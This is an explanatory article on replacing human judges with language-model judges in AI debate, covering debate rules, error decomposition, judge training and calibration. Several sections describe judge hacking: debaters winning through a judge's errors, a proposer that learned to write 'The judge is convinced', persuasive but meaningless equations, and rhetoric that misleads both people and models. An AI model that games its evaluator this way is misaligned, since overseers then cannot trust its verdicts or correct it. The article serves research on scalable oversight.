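# Language-model judges as substitutes for human judges in AI debate

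## The debate game and why a model replaces the human judge

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue over a question, a judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. The 2018 plan called for a human judge, but later training experiments have usually used a language model instead.

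The debate proposal starts from a limit on learning from human feedback. For some tasks, such as labelling pictures, a person can show a system what to do. For others, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For a third kind of task, the flaw in a bad answer is so subtle that a person cannot tell it from a good answer even after seeing both. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether the flaw is real, so the objection needs checking too. In a debate, this exchange of objections continues until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), the idea grew out of Christiano's earlier work on breaking hard questions into easier ones.

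### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript, meaning the written record of the debate, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

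The judge also needs instructions in plain language. The paper suggests awarding victory to "the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and his co-authors wanted debate to provide a reward signal during training that would make the system's opening answer honest. Once training is over, the system can give its answer without running the rest of the debate.

A single model usually plays both sides. This is called self-play, and it had already produced very strong programs for chess and Go. The two debaters are about equally strong, so neither can get away with lies merely because the other is too weak to catch them. The game also gets harder as the model improves.

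Irving and colleagues make the debaters compete instead of rewarding both whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that the training procedure could apply. Two debaters with a shared reward could settle on lies that fit together, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that points out the lie, and training will push both towards honesty. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. The hope is that at every equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

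The paper treats the claim as empirical. It may hold for only some kinds of question, and it depends on the judge, since a refutation helps a debater only if the judge recognises it. Training could also fail to find an honest equilibrium even if one exists. The paper describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, so whichever debater starts lying again wins for a while.

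### Alaska or Bali

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. A person who hears only that cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

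The debate ends when one side runs out of replies, not when the judge feels sure. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about passports, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, never having heard of expedited service.

The debate also leaves out a great deal, such as Bali's beaches, the pleasant Alaskan summer and Hawaii. A full comparison would be an enormous branching tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because each debater chose its best move at every step. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she should have used it. For the same reason, a debater may not switch arguments halfway. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion with "no, Hawaii", she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The path is much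 weaker evidence when the debaters are weak, since the decisive point may be on a branch that neither of them found.

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the person with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. This judge can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single answer and its supporting evidence. When it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a far larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

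For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob points again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. Otherwise, the judge only has to add and subtract, while the debaters need to know the count for any range that might come up. An honest Alice wins because Bob has no false count to point to.

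The paper presents this only as an analogy. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and people are not reliable algorithms because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The mathematics suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits debate in practice. Experiments are needed to determine whether people are above that threshold, and a model that imitates people must be above it too.

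### Too many debates for people to judge

Training by self-play takes a very large number of verdicts. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, with 64 questions debated eight times each, or 512 debates, per training step. A run of about 100 steps needs some 51,000 verdicts. The computing for such a run cost roughly $250, but a person who spent ten minutes judging each debate would need about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Comparing four set-ups three times each takes twelve runs. The verdicts must also arrive quickly, because each step updates the model that will argue in the next one.

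Experiments with human judges are slower. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people to debate and judge questions about short stories. They collected the sessions from February to August 2023, and nearly a year passed between the first pilots and the final results. Paying more judges would not remove every obstacle. A judge should not already know the answer, so each participant could judge only one question per story. In most subjects, people also learn the topic as they judge more questions about it.

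The 2018 paper anticipated the shortage and briefly proposed a solution. People judge some of the debates, and a machine-learning model learns to predict their verdicts. A reward model learns from human ratings in the same way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning ratings into a training signal. The predictor then judges most of the debates. The developer checks how well it matches people by giving both the same debates and comparing their verdicts. In its plain-language summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI likewise expects future judges to be humans or models that learn from "sparse human judgements."

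This was expected to work on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. An amateur who could not find any of the moves in a professional game of Go can still tell who won by counting the score. If debates are like that, the predictor can be weaker than the debaters and can learn from less data.

The assumption is plausible but does not fully support the conclusion. A judgment that people find easy may still be hard for a model to learn from few examples. Deciding whether an objection really answers an argument, for instance, follows no written rule, unlike scoring a Go board. Training also rewards the debaters for whatever wins, including any kind of argument that the model judge and the people it imitates would judge differently, so the model's agreement with people on last month's debates may be a poor guide to its agreement on next month's. Michael and colleagues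 therefore recommend that people keep supervising the model judge as the debaters improve and the questions move into new subjects. Comparing the model's verdicts with people's on the same debates also measures only whether they agree, not whether the verdicts are correct.

Another way to save human time is to keep a person involved but ask them fewer questions. In the theoretical model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), the debaters predict what a person would say about each step of an argument, and only the verifier, which acts as the judge, questions a real person. The human time needed for training is then measured by the number of questions the verifier asks. This can greatly reduce the human work per debate, but 51,000 debates with one human question each would still need 51,000 human answers.

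### Three kinds of stand-in judge

A stand-in judge is a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person. Researchers have made such judges by training a model on human verdicts, training it on correct answers, or prompting it.

Training the judge on human verdicts is closest to the 2018 plan. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments, including those of Michael and colleagues. They wanted to use the model's probability for each answer as a reward, but with instructions alone, its probabilities were overconfident. Before fine-tuning, the model was also too agreeable. When a single debater argued for one answer, the model sided with the debater 72% of the time, although the debater was right in only half of the cases.

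Other judges learn from the correct answers, which experimenters know independently of the debate. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge model received a question about a story it could not read, two possible answers and an argument for each. It learned to predict which answer was correct while the debaters learned to persuade it. This method uses no human verdicts, but it requires questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. The update therefore proposes training the judge on questions with known answers, then stopping its training and testing whether it still steers debaters towards the truth on a new task.

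The cheapest option is a general-purpose model with a prompt that explains the job. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way to judge a stronger Gemini model's solutions to math problems. They sampled eight verdicts on every debate and used the average as the reward, so a debater with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Such a judge has never been trained on anyone's verdicts on debates, so any agreement it has with people or with the truth comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt.

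A judge can combine these types. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge might learn from a mixture of correct answers and human probabilities. Wells and colleagues prompted their judges, but note that a developer could also fine-tune such a model on a small set of human judgments.

### Variations on the game and ways to lose it

Under the 2018 rules, no debater has to lie, since each chooses its own answer. Many experiments instead assign the sides so that one debater always defends a wrong answer, which lets the experimenters see whether the judge notices. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person must rate the output of a system that may be misleading them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong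 LLMs* (2024) includes a variant called open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for.

Recent training experiments often use only one answer. A proposer gives and defends it, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether it stands. Wells and colleagues preferred this format because two debaters who could choose their own answers often arrived at essentially the same solution and then argued about minor details.

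A frozen judge is one whose weights stay fixed while the debaters train. Irving and colleagues already held the judge fixed in a small experiment with images of digits, reasoning that training it alongside the debaters would require already knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Many studies don't train the debaters either and instead use best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) treats this as a preview of training that takes less compute. Best-of-N can only select from responses the model might have given anyway, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually teach it new ones.

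Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to human judges as well, when AI systems learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the debaters, for instance by limiting the length of a critique.

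Detecting judge hacking requires some questions with known answers, which can be used to measure two kinds of accuracy. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with the correct answer. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides, and it matters more for a system that will answer questions without any debate. A proposer that wins more often while its answers get worse is hacking the judge. Judge accuracy can also fall while proposer accuracy rises, if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers.

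## What the judge's verdict should match: truth or human judgment

A language-model judge can give a verdict that hardly any person would give, or it can copy a mistake that most people make. Training on more human verdicts helps only with the first problem, so anyone who trains a judge has to decide whether it should match people or the truth.

### Splitting the judge's error

Take debates in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. For any transcript t, three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the proposer's chance of winning:

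- T(t) is its chance with an ideal judge, who weighs everything in the transcript correctly.
- H(t) is its chance with a human judge. If 70 out of 100 people would side with the proposer, H(t) is 0.7.
- J(t) is its chance with the stand-in judge.

The model's error then splits into two parts:

J(t) − T(t) = [J(t) − H(t)] + [H(t) − T(t)]

The difference J − H is the imitation error, and H − T is the human error. The two can cancel. Suppose people give 0.6 to an argument that deserves 0.9, and the model gives it 0.9. The imitation error is +0.3 and the human error is −0.3, so they sum to zero. A developer who compared the model only with people would count its correct score as an error.

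The ideal verdict can differ from the ground truth because even an ideal judge sees only what the debaters put in the transcript. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate and measures the distance between the winning answer and the true one. In the simplest version, the judge updates its beliefs correctly on every fact the debaters reveal, but it can consider only a limited number of facts. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven switches are on, and each debater may reveal ten. Knowing ten switches leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, and the debater who would lose if the eleventh were revealed can spend its turns on something irrelevant. The best answer for both debaters is therefore "50%", which is wrong however the switches are set, and a better judge would not help because the debate is too short.

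During training, the proposer's reward is J(t) and the critic's is 1 − J(t). H and T appear in neither, so the debaters' incentives depend on J alone. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest treating the judge as one of the game's settings rather than as a player. Changing the judge changes the game, and possibly the best way to play it. A sound argument and a bad one that both score 0.9 earn the same reward, and training reinforces both. This can happen without any debater intending to deceive. In one of the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer picked up lines such as "The judge is convinced" because they worked on the judge.

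### One question, three judges

Suppose the question is why the Earth has seasons, and the proposer can choose among three answers. The true one is that the Earth's axis is tilted. The second is a common misconception, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The third is that the Sun's output changes, which the proposer can support with impressive but meaningless equations, a style the model judge overrates.

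The critic then picks either a weak or a strong reply. For instance, the strong reply to the misconception is that the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, when it is winter in the northern hemisphere. Each cell in the table gives the proposer's chance of winning against the weak reply, then against the strong one. The numbers are invented.

| Proposer's answer | Ideal judge | Human judge | Model judge |
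| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tilted axis (true) | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.6 |
| Distance from the Sun (misconception) | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| The Sun's output, with equations (overrated style) | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.95 / 0.9 |

The critic picks the reply that hurts the proposer most, so the proposer can count only on the lower number in each cell. With the ideal judge, that number is 0.9 for the truth, 0.1 for the misconception and 0.1 for the equations, so the truth is the best opening. With the human judge, the numbers are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, so the misconception is best. With the model, they are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so the equations are best.

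The imitation error and the human error appear in different rows. When the critic gives its strong reply to the equations, the imitation error is 0.8 and the human error is zero. After the critic's strong reply to the misconception, the model copies people perfectly, but the human error is 0.6. People also underrate the truth by 0.3 after the strong reply. If a developer removed all the imitation error, the proposer would stop using the equations and teach the misconception instead.

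Suppose the developer validates the model judge before training, on a sample of debates in which 1% of transcripts contain the equations. The model matches the human judge exactly on the other 99%, so the average gap between them is at most 0.008 (1% of 0.8). Training then teaches the proposer to use the equations every time and the critic to give its strong reply. On the new transcripts the average gap is 0.8, a hundred times larger, although the model judge has not changed.

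### What close agreement on every transcript guarantees

The value of a game is the proposer's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible. In the example, it is 0.9 with the ideal judge, 0.7 with the human and 0.9 with the model. If J and H meet a much stronger standard of agreement, differing by at most e on every transcript the debaters could produce, the values of the games they judge are guaranteed to differ by at most e.

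For any opening, let r be the critic's reply that most lowers the proposer's chance of winning with the human judge. If the critic uses r with the model judge, the proposer's chance is at most e higher than with the human. The critic may have an even better reply with the model, which would only lower that chance. So for every opening, including the best one, the proposer's chance is at most e higher with the model than with the human, and the value of the model's game is therefore at most e higher. Swapping the judges in the argument shows that the value of the human's game is at most e higher than the model's.

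In a longer debate, the same reasoning applies to the last turn, then to the turn before it, and so on back to the opening. The result also holds when the players move at the same time and choose at random among their options. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), a pure game theory paper, includes a proof for zero-sum games that can be written as a table of payoffs. If no payoff in one table exceeds its counterpart in another by more than e, then for any pair of random strategies, the average payoff in the first table exceeds that in the second by at most e. The same bound holds when one player chooses a strategy to minimise the average payoff and the other chooses one to maximise it.

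The bound also applies to the ideal judge. The value of the model's game differs from the value of the ideal game by at most the largest imitation error plus the largest human error.

Two games can have close values even when different answers win them. In the seasons example, the ideal game and the model's game both have a value of 0.9, but the proposer wins the first with the truth and the second with meaningless equations. This can happen even if the error is tiny everywhere. If two openings secure 0.70 and 0.69 with the human judge, an error of 0.01 on each can reverse their order.

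The winner is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than 2e, because the error can lower the winner by e and raise the runner-up by e. With the ideal judge, the truth about the seasons leads by 0.8, so any judge that is always less than 0.4 away from the ideal verdict would still reward the truth. That is a lenient standard for a single transcript, but the judge has to meet it on all of them. The human judge in the table misses it only once, by giving the misconception 0.7 instead of 0.1 after the strong reply, and that is enough to make the misconception win.

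### Why average agreement is not enough

A validation sample estimates the judge's average error, which can be close to zero even when the largest error is close to 1, as long as transcripts with large errors are rare. If a type of transcript makes up one in 10,000, a sample of 300 debates will miss it about 97% of the time. A training run with 51,000 debates, the number in the mathematics experiment described earlier, would produce it about five times by chance. If the judge overrates it, training will make it more common each time it appears.

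The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses the same problem for human judges. It assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, and considers whether that means a share of the questions they normally receive or of the questions that trained debaters lead them to. Even if people get few ordinary questions wrong, nearly all the questions debaters lead them to could be among those few. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

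A small version of this happened in the 2018 experiment with images of digits, where the judge saw only a few pixels. When the experimenters chose the pixels at random, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. When debaters chose them, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn digit, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

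An average is informative if it covers the right debates. Kovařík and Carey define one standard for debate in the worst case and another in expectation, but even the second averages over debates between players at equilibrium. A developer can approximate this by comparing the judge with people on transcripts from the current, trained debaters. Transcripts from untrained debaters, or from debaters defending assigned answers, are much weaker evidence about the worst case. Carro and colleagues, whose debaters argued for assigned statements, note this limitation of their own results.

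The institute's post also sketches a rule that would tolerate some errors. The critic may overwrite the human answers to a small share of questions, which it must commit to in advance. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win only with an argument that survives errors on that share. In the seasons game, a critic allowed to overwrite 1% of the validation sample could use all of it on the equations. The equations would then stop winning, and the misconception would again be the best opening, as it is with the human judge. The rule therefore handles rare errors but does not correct common ones.

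A commenter on the post pointed out that it also has a weakness. Any single question is a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the critic might overwrite every answer that bears on it and defeat a proposer who is right. The commenter also asked how to measure the share of human errors on questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise the allowance until useful work starts to suffer and then lower it a little.

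### Training on human verdicts

People can give a verdict on any debate transcript, even one about a question that nobody has answered. When the question is subjective and has no correct answer, human verdicts are the only thing a developer can train the judge to match. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models debate subjective questions, so the researchers could not measure judge accuracy. They used a language model as the judge, and acknowledge that it may be a poor substitute for people on topics where prior beliefs matter so much.

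When a question is about what people want, the true answer depends on people. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples is which restaurant to visit, where the error of an answer is how dissatisfied the person would be there. Human data is therefore indispensable, but a human verdict can still be wrong. A diner who reads a lively debate may choose a restaurant and regret it. A biased judge can also be wrong about a moral question, and Irving and colleagues left it to future experiments to find out whether debate helps such a judge.

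Using human verdicts as the target also lets a developer measure imitation error at any point in training, even without knowing the correct answer to the question being debated. If ten people read the debate about why the Earth has seasons, with the meaningless equations and the strong reply, about nine will side with the critic, while the model almost always sides with the proposer.

A judge that learns to match human verdicts also learns people's mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric can produce such mistakes. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use more jargon, to contain logical fallacies or to exploit anchoring, the pull of whatever a person reads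 first. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect was guilty. The rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

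The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. However, a debater in training would search for effective rhetoric too, and for much longer. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which might have moved an ideal judge slightly. Because of the selection step, these manipulations had worked on models before they worked on people. When a manipulation misleads both, J and H move away from T while J − H stays small, and no comparison between the model and people will reveal the error.

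A developer can try to improve the human verdicts before the model learns from them. To counter people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to those who judge well, or teaching people to judge better. A study by Carro and colleagues gives some support for voting. It tested people on scientific topics about which roughly half of them began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that of groups that weighted their votes by confidence from 45.8% to 65.3%. If these figures are typical, the model should learn from group verdicts, although about a third of them would still be wrong.

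### Training on correct answers

Training the judge on ground truth removes people's mistakes from the target. In the seasons game, a judge that matched T exactly would reward the true answer, but a perfect copy of the human judge would not.

In practice, training a judge on correct answers moves it towards T but not all the way. Each training example consists of a transcript and a label for whether the proposer was right. If the training penalises misplaced confidence, the judge scores best by reporting how often the proposer is right in similar transcripts. That frequency depends on who wrote the transcripts. If the debaters in the training data used equations mostly when they were right, the judge will learn to treat equations as a sign of truth. Debaters later trained against this judge can add equations to any argument, right or wrong, so a judge trained only on correct answers can still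 overrate a style.

The more basic objection is that debate is meant for questions without known answers. For this reason, Irving and colleagues warned that training the judge together with the debaters would be "particularly bad as a test of debate". A developer with an answer key for every debate could reward the debaters for correct answers without using a judge. Training on the key would also correct the judge each time the debaters found a new way to fool it. Success would therefore be weak evidence that debate works on questions without a key.

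Their warning does not rule out training a judge on correct answers before the debates begin. They trained their own digit judge this way, using correctly labelled images with randomly chosen pixels. The debater with the right digit won most games, although the judge had never seen pixels chosen to persuade it.

In reply to the objection, this suggests that training on known questions may carry over to unknown ones. The judge needs to learn how to evaluate a debate, not the answers to open questions. For instance, it needs to notice when a debater contradicts itself, leaves an objection unanswered or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. A judge might learn these skills on solved physics problems and apply them to unsolved ones.

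It is hard to check whether the skills have carried over. The post version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that developers have to predict how a system will generalise to tasks that are hard to supervise, because they cannot evaluate its performance there directly. They can run a partial test by training the judge on some subjects and testing it on another subject with known answers. But a language model may have met those answers in its original training, and may recall them instead of judging the debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, five commercial models chose the correct statement between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate. A model cannot recall the answer to an open question, so a judge that scores well on the partial test could still fail on such questions.

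The choice of target therefore depends on which error is likely to be larger on the questions the developer cares about. Human verdicts are the better target when people judge well with the help of a debate, or when their wishes are part of the answer. Correct answers are better when people share strong misconceptions and the open questions are similar enough to solved ones for the judge's skills to transfer. A developer can also use both, training on correct answers where they exist and collecting human verdicts on debates about new questions.

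The combination doesn't settle what to do when the two disagree. Suppose a judge trained on correct answers has learned to reject the misconception about the seasons but still overrates the equations. After the critic's strong reply, the judge differs from people by 0.6 on the misconception, where people are wrong, and by 0.8 on the equations, where the judge is wrong. For the seasons, the developer can look up the answer. On an open question, they would see two large disagreements and would have to examine the arguments themselves to find out which side was wrong in each.

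## Training or prompting a model to judge debates

Developers train a judge in nearly the same way whether they want it to match human verdicts or the correct answers. They collect debate transcripts, label each one, and adjust a language model until its verdicts fit the labels. The steps below use human verdicts as labels, as the 2018 plan did.

### Questions and debaters

The developer first needs questions that the judge cannot answer without the debate. Otherwise, the judge can learn to answer from memory and ignore the arguments. Both main experiments with trained judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the parts they quote.

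To check that the judge is using the arguments, the developer can train a second copy on only the questions and answers. If this "blind" judge improves just as much on new questions, the real judge has learned about the questions rather than how to judge. The test questions also need to be about different stories from those in the training transcripts, because otherwise the judge could score well by remembering quotations. Arnesen and colleagues dropped every test question that shared a story with a training transcript, which left 433.

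The transcripts should come from a mix of debaters, including some who are wrong and some who hide it well, so that the judge doesn't learn to treat a certain style as evidence of truth. Arnesen and colleagues used 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, some by people and some by GPT-4 models. A judge trained only on debates might never learn that a confident consultant, who has no opponent, is wrong half the time.

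### Verdicts with confidence

People then read the transcripts and say which side they think is right and how sure they are. Michael and colleagues had their judges assign a probability to each answer. Without these probabilities, a verdict from someone who is 51% sure looks the same as one from someone who is 99% sure, and training pushes the model towards certainty on both.

Carro and colleagues also asked judges for a verdict and a confidence score before the debate. Without these initial answers, a developer may mistake what the judges already knew for an effect of the debate. Highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable in their study, which is another reason to record confidence.

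Stated confidence differs from H(t), the share of people who would side with the proposer. If a hundred people are each 70% sure that the proposer is right, all of them side with it, so H(t) is 1, but their average confidence is 0.7. A judge trained on one measure and validated against the other will appear to make large errors on debates where people agree without being certain.

The human verdict used as a label should also be based on the same text that the model reads. For some consultancies, Arnesen and colleagues showed the model only the first round, although the human judge had read three before giving a verdict. This could have taught the model to be as confident after one round as the human was after three. They justified the choice by citing earlier studies in which extra rounds did not make judges more accurate, and their trained judge was well calibrated.

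Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that existing datasets rarely record a debate's speeches, evidence and verdict together. They also want judges to explain their decisions, which would help researchers tell whether a verdict came from the arguments or from a bias such as anchoring.

### Fitting the model to the verdicts

Let h be the probability that a human judge gave the proposer on transcript t, and J(t) the probability that the model gives. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy:

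L(t) = −[h ln J(t) + (1 − h) ln(1 − J(t))]

Training lowers the average of L over all the transcripts. Suppose h is 0.7. If the model outputs 0.9, the loss is −(0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1), or about 0.765. If it outputs 0.7, the loss is 0.611, the lowest possible value for this transcript. If it outputs 0.5, the loss is 0.693. The overconfident output of 0.9 therefore has a higher loss than 0.5, even though it picks the same winner as the human.

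The model computes its probability J from a score z, called a logit, using J = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of the loss with respect to z is J − h, which here is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Because the slope is positive, training lowers z until J reaches 0.7, where the slope is zero.

When judges give verdicts without probabilities, h is always 0 or 1. This does little harm if several people judge each transcript. If seven out of ten side with the proposer, for example, the average of their losses is the same as the loss for h = 0.7. With only one verdict per transcript, the model has to learn how uncertain judges are from similar transcripts that received different verdicts. If it trains too long on a small set, it will memorise the verdicts instead.

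Arnesen and colleagues applied this loss indirectly. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to write the winner's name and a confidence between 50% and 100%, and this kind of fine-tuning applies cross-entropy to each piece of text the model writes. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote.

### Swapping the order

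Language models can favour an argument because of its position in the transcript. If the first speaker were right in most of the training data, the judge would learn to favour whoever speaks first. To prevent this, the developer can include each training transcript twice, once in each order, and switch the label to match.

The same swap helps when the judge gives verdicts. Suppose a debater gets 0.75 when its speech comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, so going first added 0.1 and going second subtracted 0.1. Carro and colleagues swapped the speeches within each round, so their 100 pairs of statements produced 200 debates. Arnesen and colleagues put the debaters in random order, which needs only one verdict per debate. The effect of position then cancels out over many debates, but it still adds noise to the reward in any single debate.

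The swap works only if the debaters write their speeches at the same time. A critic who replies to a proposer has to come second, so a bias towards the last speaker always favours the same role. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer a rebuttal after the critique, they could only tell the judge to ignore who spoke last.

### Checking calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the proposer is right. For example, the proposer should be right in about 70% of the transcripts where the judge gives it a 0.7 probability of being right. To test this, the developer groups held-out transcripts by the judge's probability and uses the correct answers to check how often the proposer was right in each group. The developer can also run the test with human verdicts in place of the correct answers. If people make systematic mistakes, a judge can pass one test and fail the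 other.

Poor calibration can distort the reward even when the judge picks the right winner. Suppose one speech justifies 60% confidence that the debater is right and a better speech justifies 85%, but the judge reports 99% for both. Both speeches then receive the same reward, so training does not favor the better one. GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities clustered near 0% and 100% before Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it.

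The developer has to check a judge's accuracy as well as its calibration. If the proposer is right half the time, a judge that outputs 0.5 for every debate is perfectly calibrated but useless.

### Testing on unfamiliar debaters

Finally, the developer sets aside a test set of transcripts from debaters that do not appear in the training set. If the split is random, the same debaters appear in both sets, and a judge that has only learned their habits will pass the test. This is a problem because the judge will have to evaluate a model whose style keeps changing during debate training.

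Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on speeches by human and GPT-4-Turbo consultants. They then gave it speeches by a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which had not yet been trained to persuade it. The judge sided with this consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant was right in half the cases. They suspect that the new consultant was less skilled or that its speeches were too different from those the judge was trained on. Testing the judge on held-out speeches from a similar model would have revealed the problem earlier, but would not have shown which explanation was correct.

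### Anthropic's judge learned from correct answers

In his 2023 experiment at Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained the judge and the debaters at the same time, all starting from versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's. A program checked the quotations against the story, and the judge was told to trust only those that passed.

The reward for the debater defending answer A was the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the other debater received the negative of this difference. If q is the judge's probability for A when it chooses between the two answers, the difference equals ln[q/(1 − q)]. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the reward of the debater defending A, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds another 2.4. A debater therefore gains slightly more by making a confident judge nearly certain than by winning over an undecided one.

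On a share of the debates, the judge also took a training step towards the correct answer. The training set had 1,586 questions, and another 500 served as the test:

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge trained on the same questions and did not improve, so the main judge's gain must have come from the arguments. Most of the gain seems to come from the judge getting better at evaluating them, since the accuracy of any one version of the judge did not depend strongly on the debaters' skill, as long as they were evenly matched. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because each accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

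In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, slides on the same project, Bowman says that model judges are likely a good proxy for humans during training. The experiment does not test this, and Anthropic's update leaves experiments with human judges for later.

### Arnesen and colleagues' judge learned from people

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first and then froze it, partly in response to a weakness in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a prompted GPT-4-Turbo judge believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024).

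A judge that trusting makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, so debate could beat consultancy simply because the comparison was unfair. Suppose the consultant is right in half the cases and the judge sides with it in 90% of all cases. Even if the judge sides with the consultant every time the consultant is right, it must also do so in 80% of the cases where the consultant is wrong, so the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 60%. At 72%, the rate for Arnesen and colleagues' own judge before fine-tuning, the ceiling is 78%.

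The human verdicts used for fine-tuning came from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. About one in ten of these verdicts may have been wrong, so the judge was also trained on some human errors.

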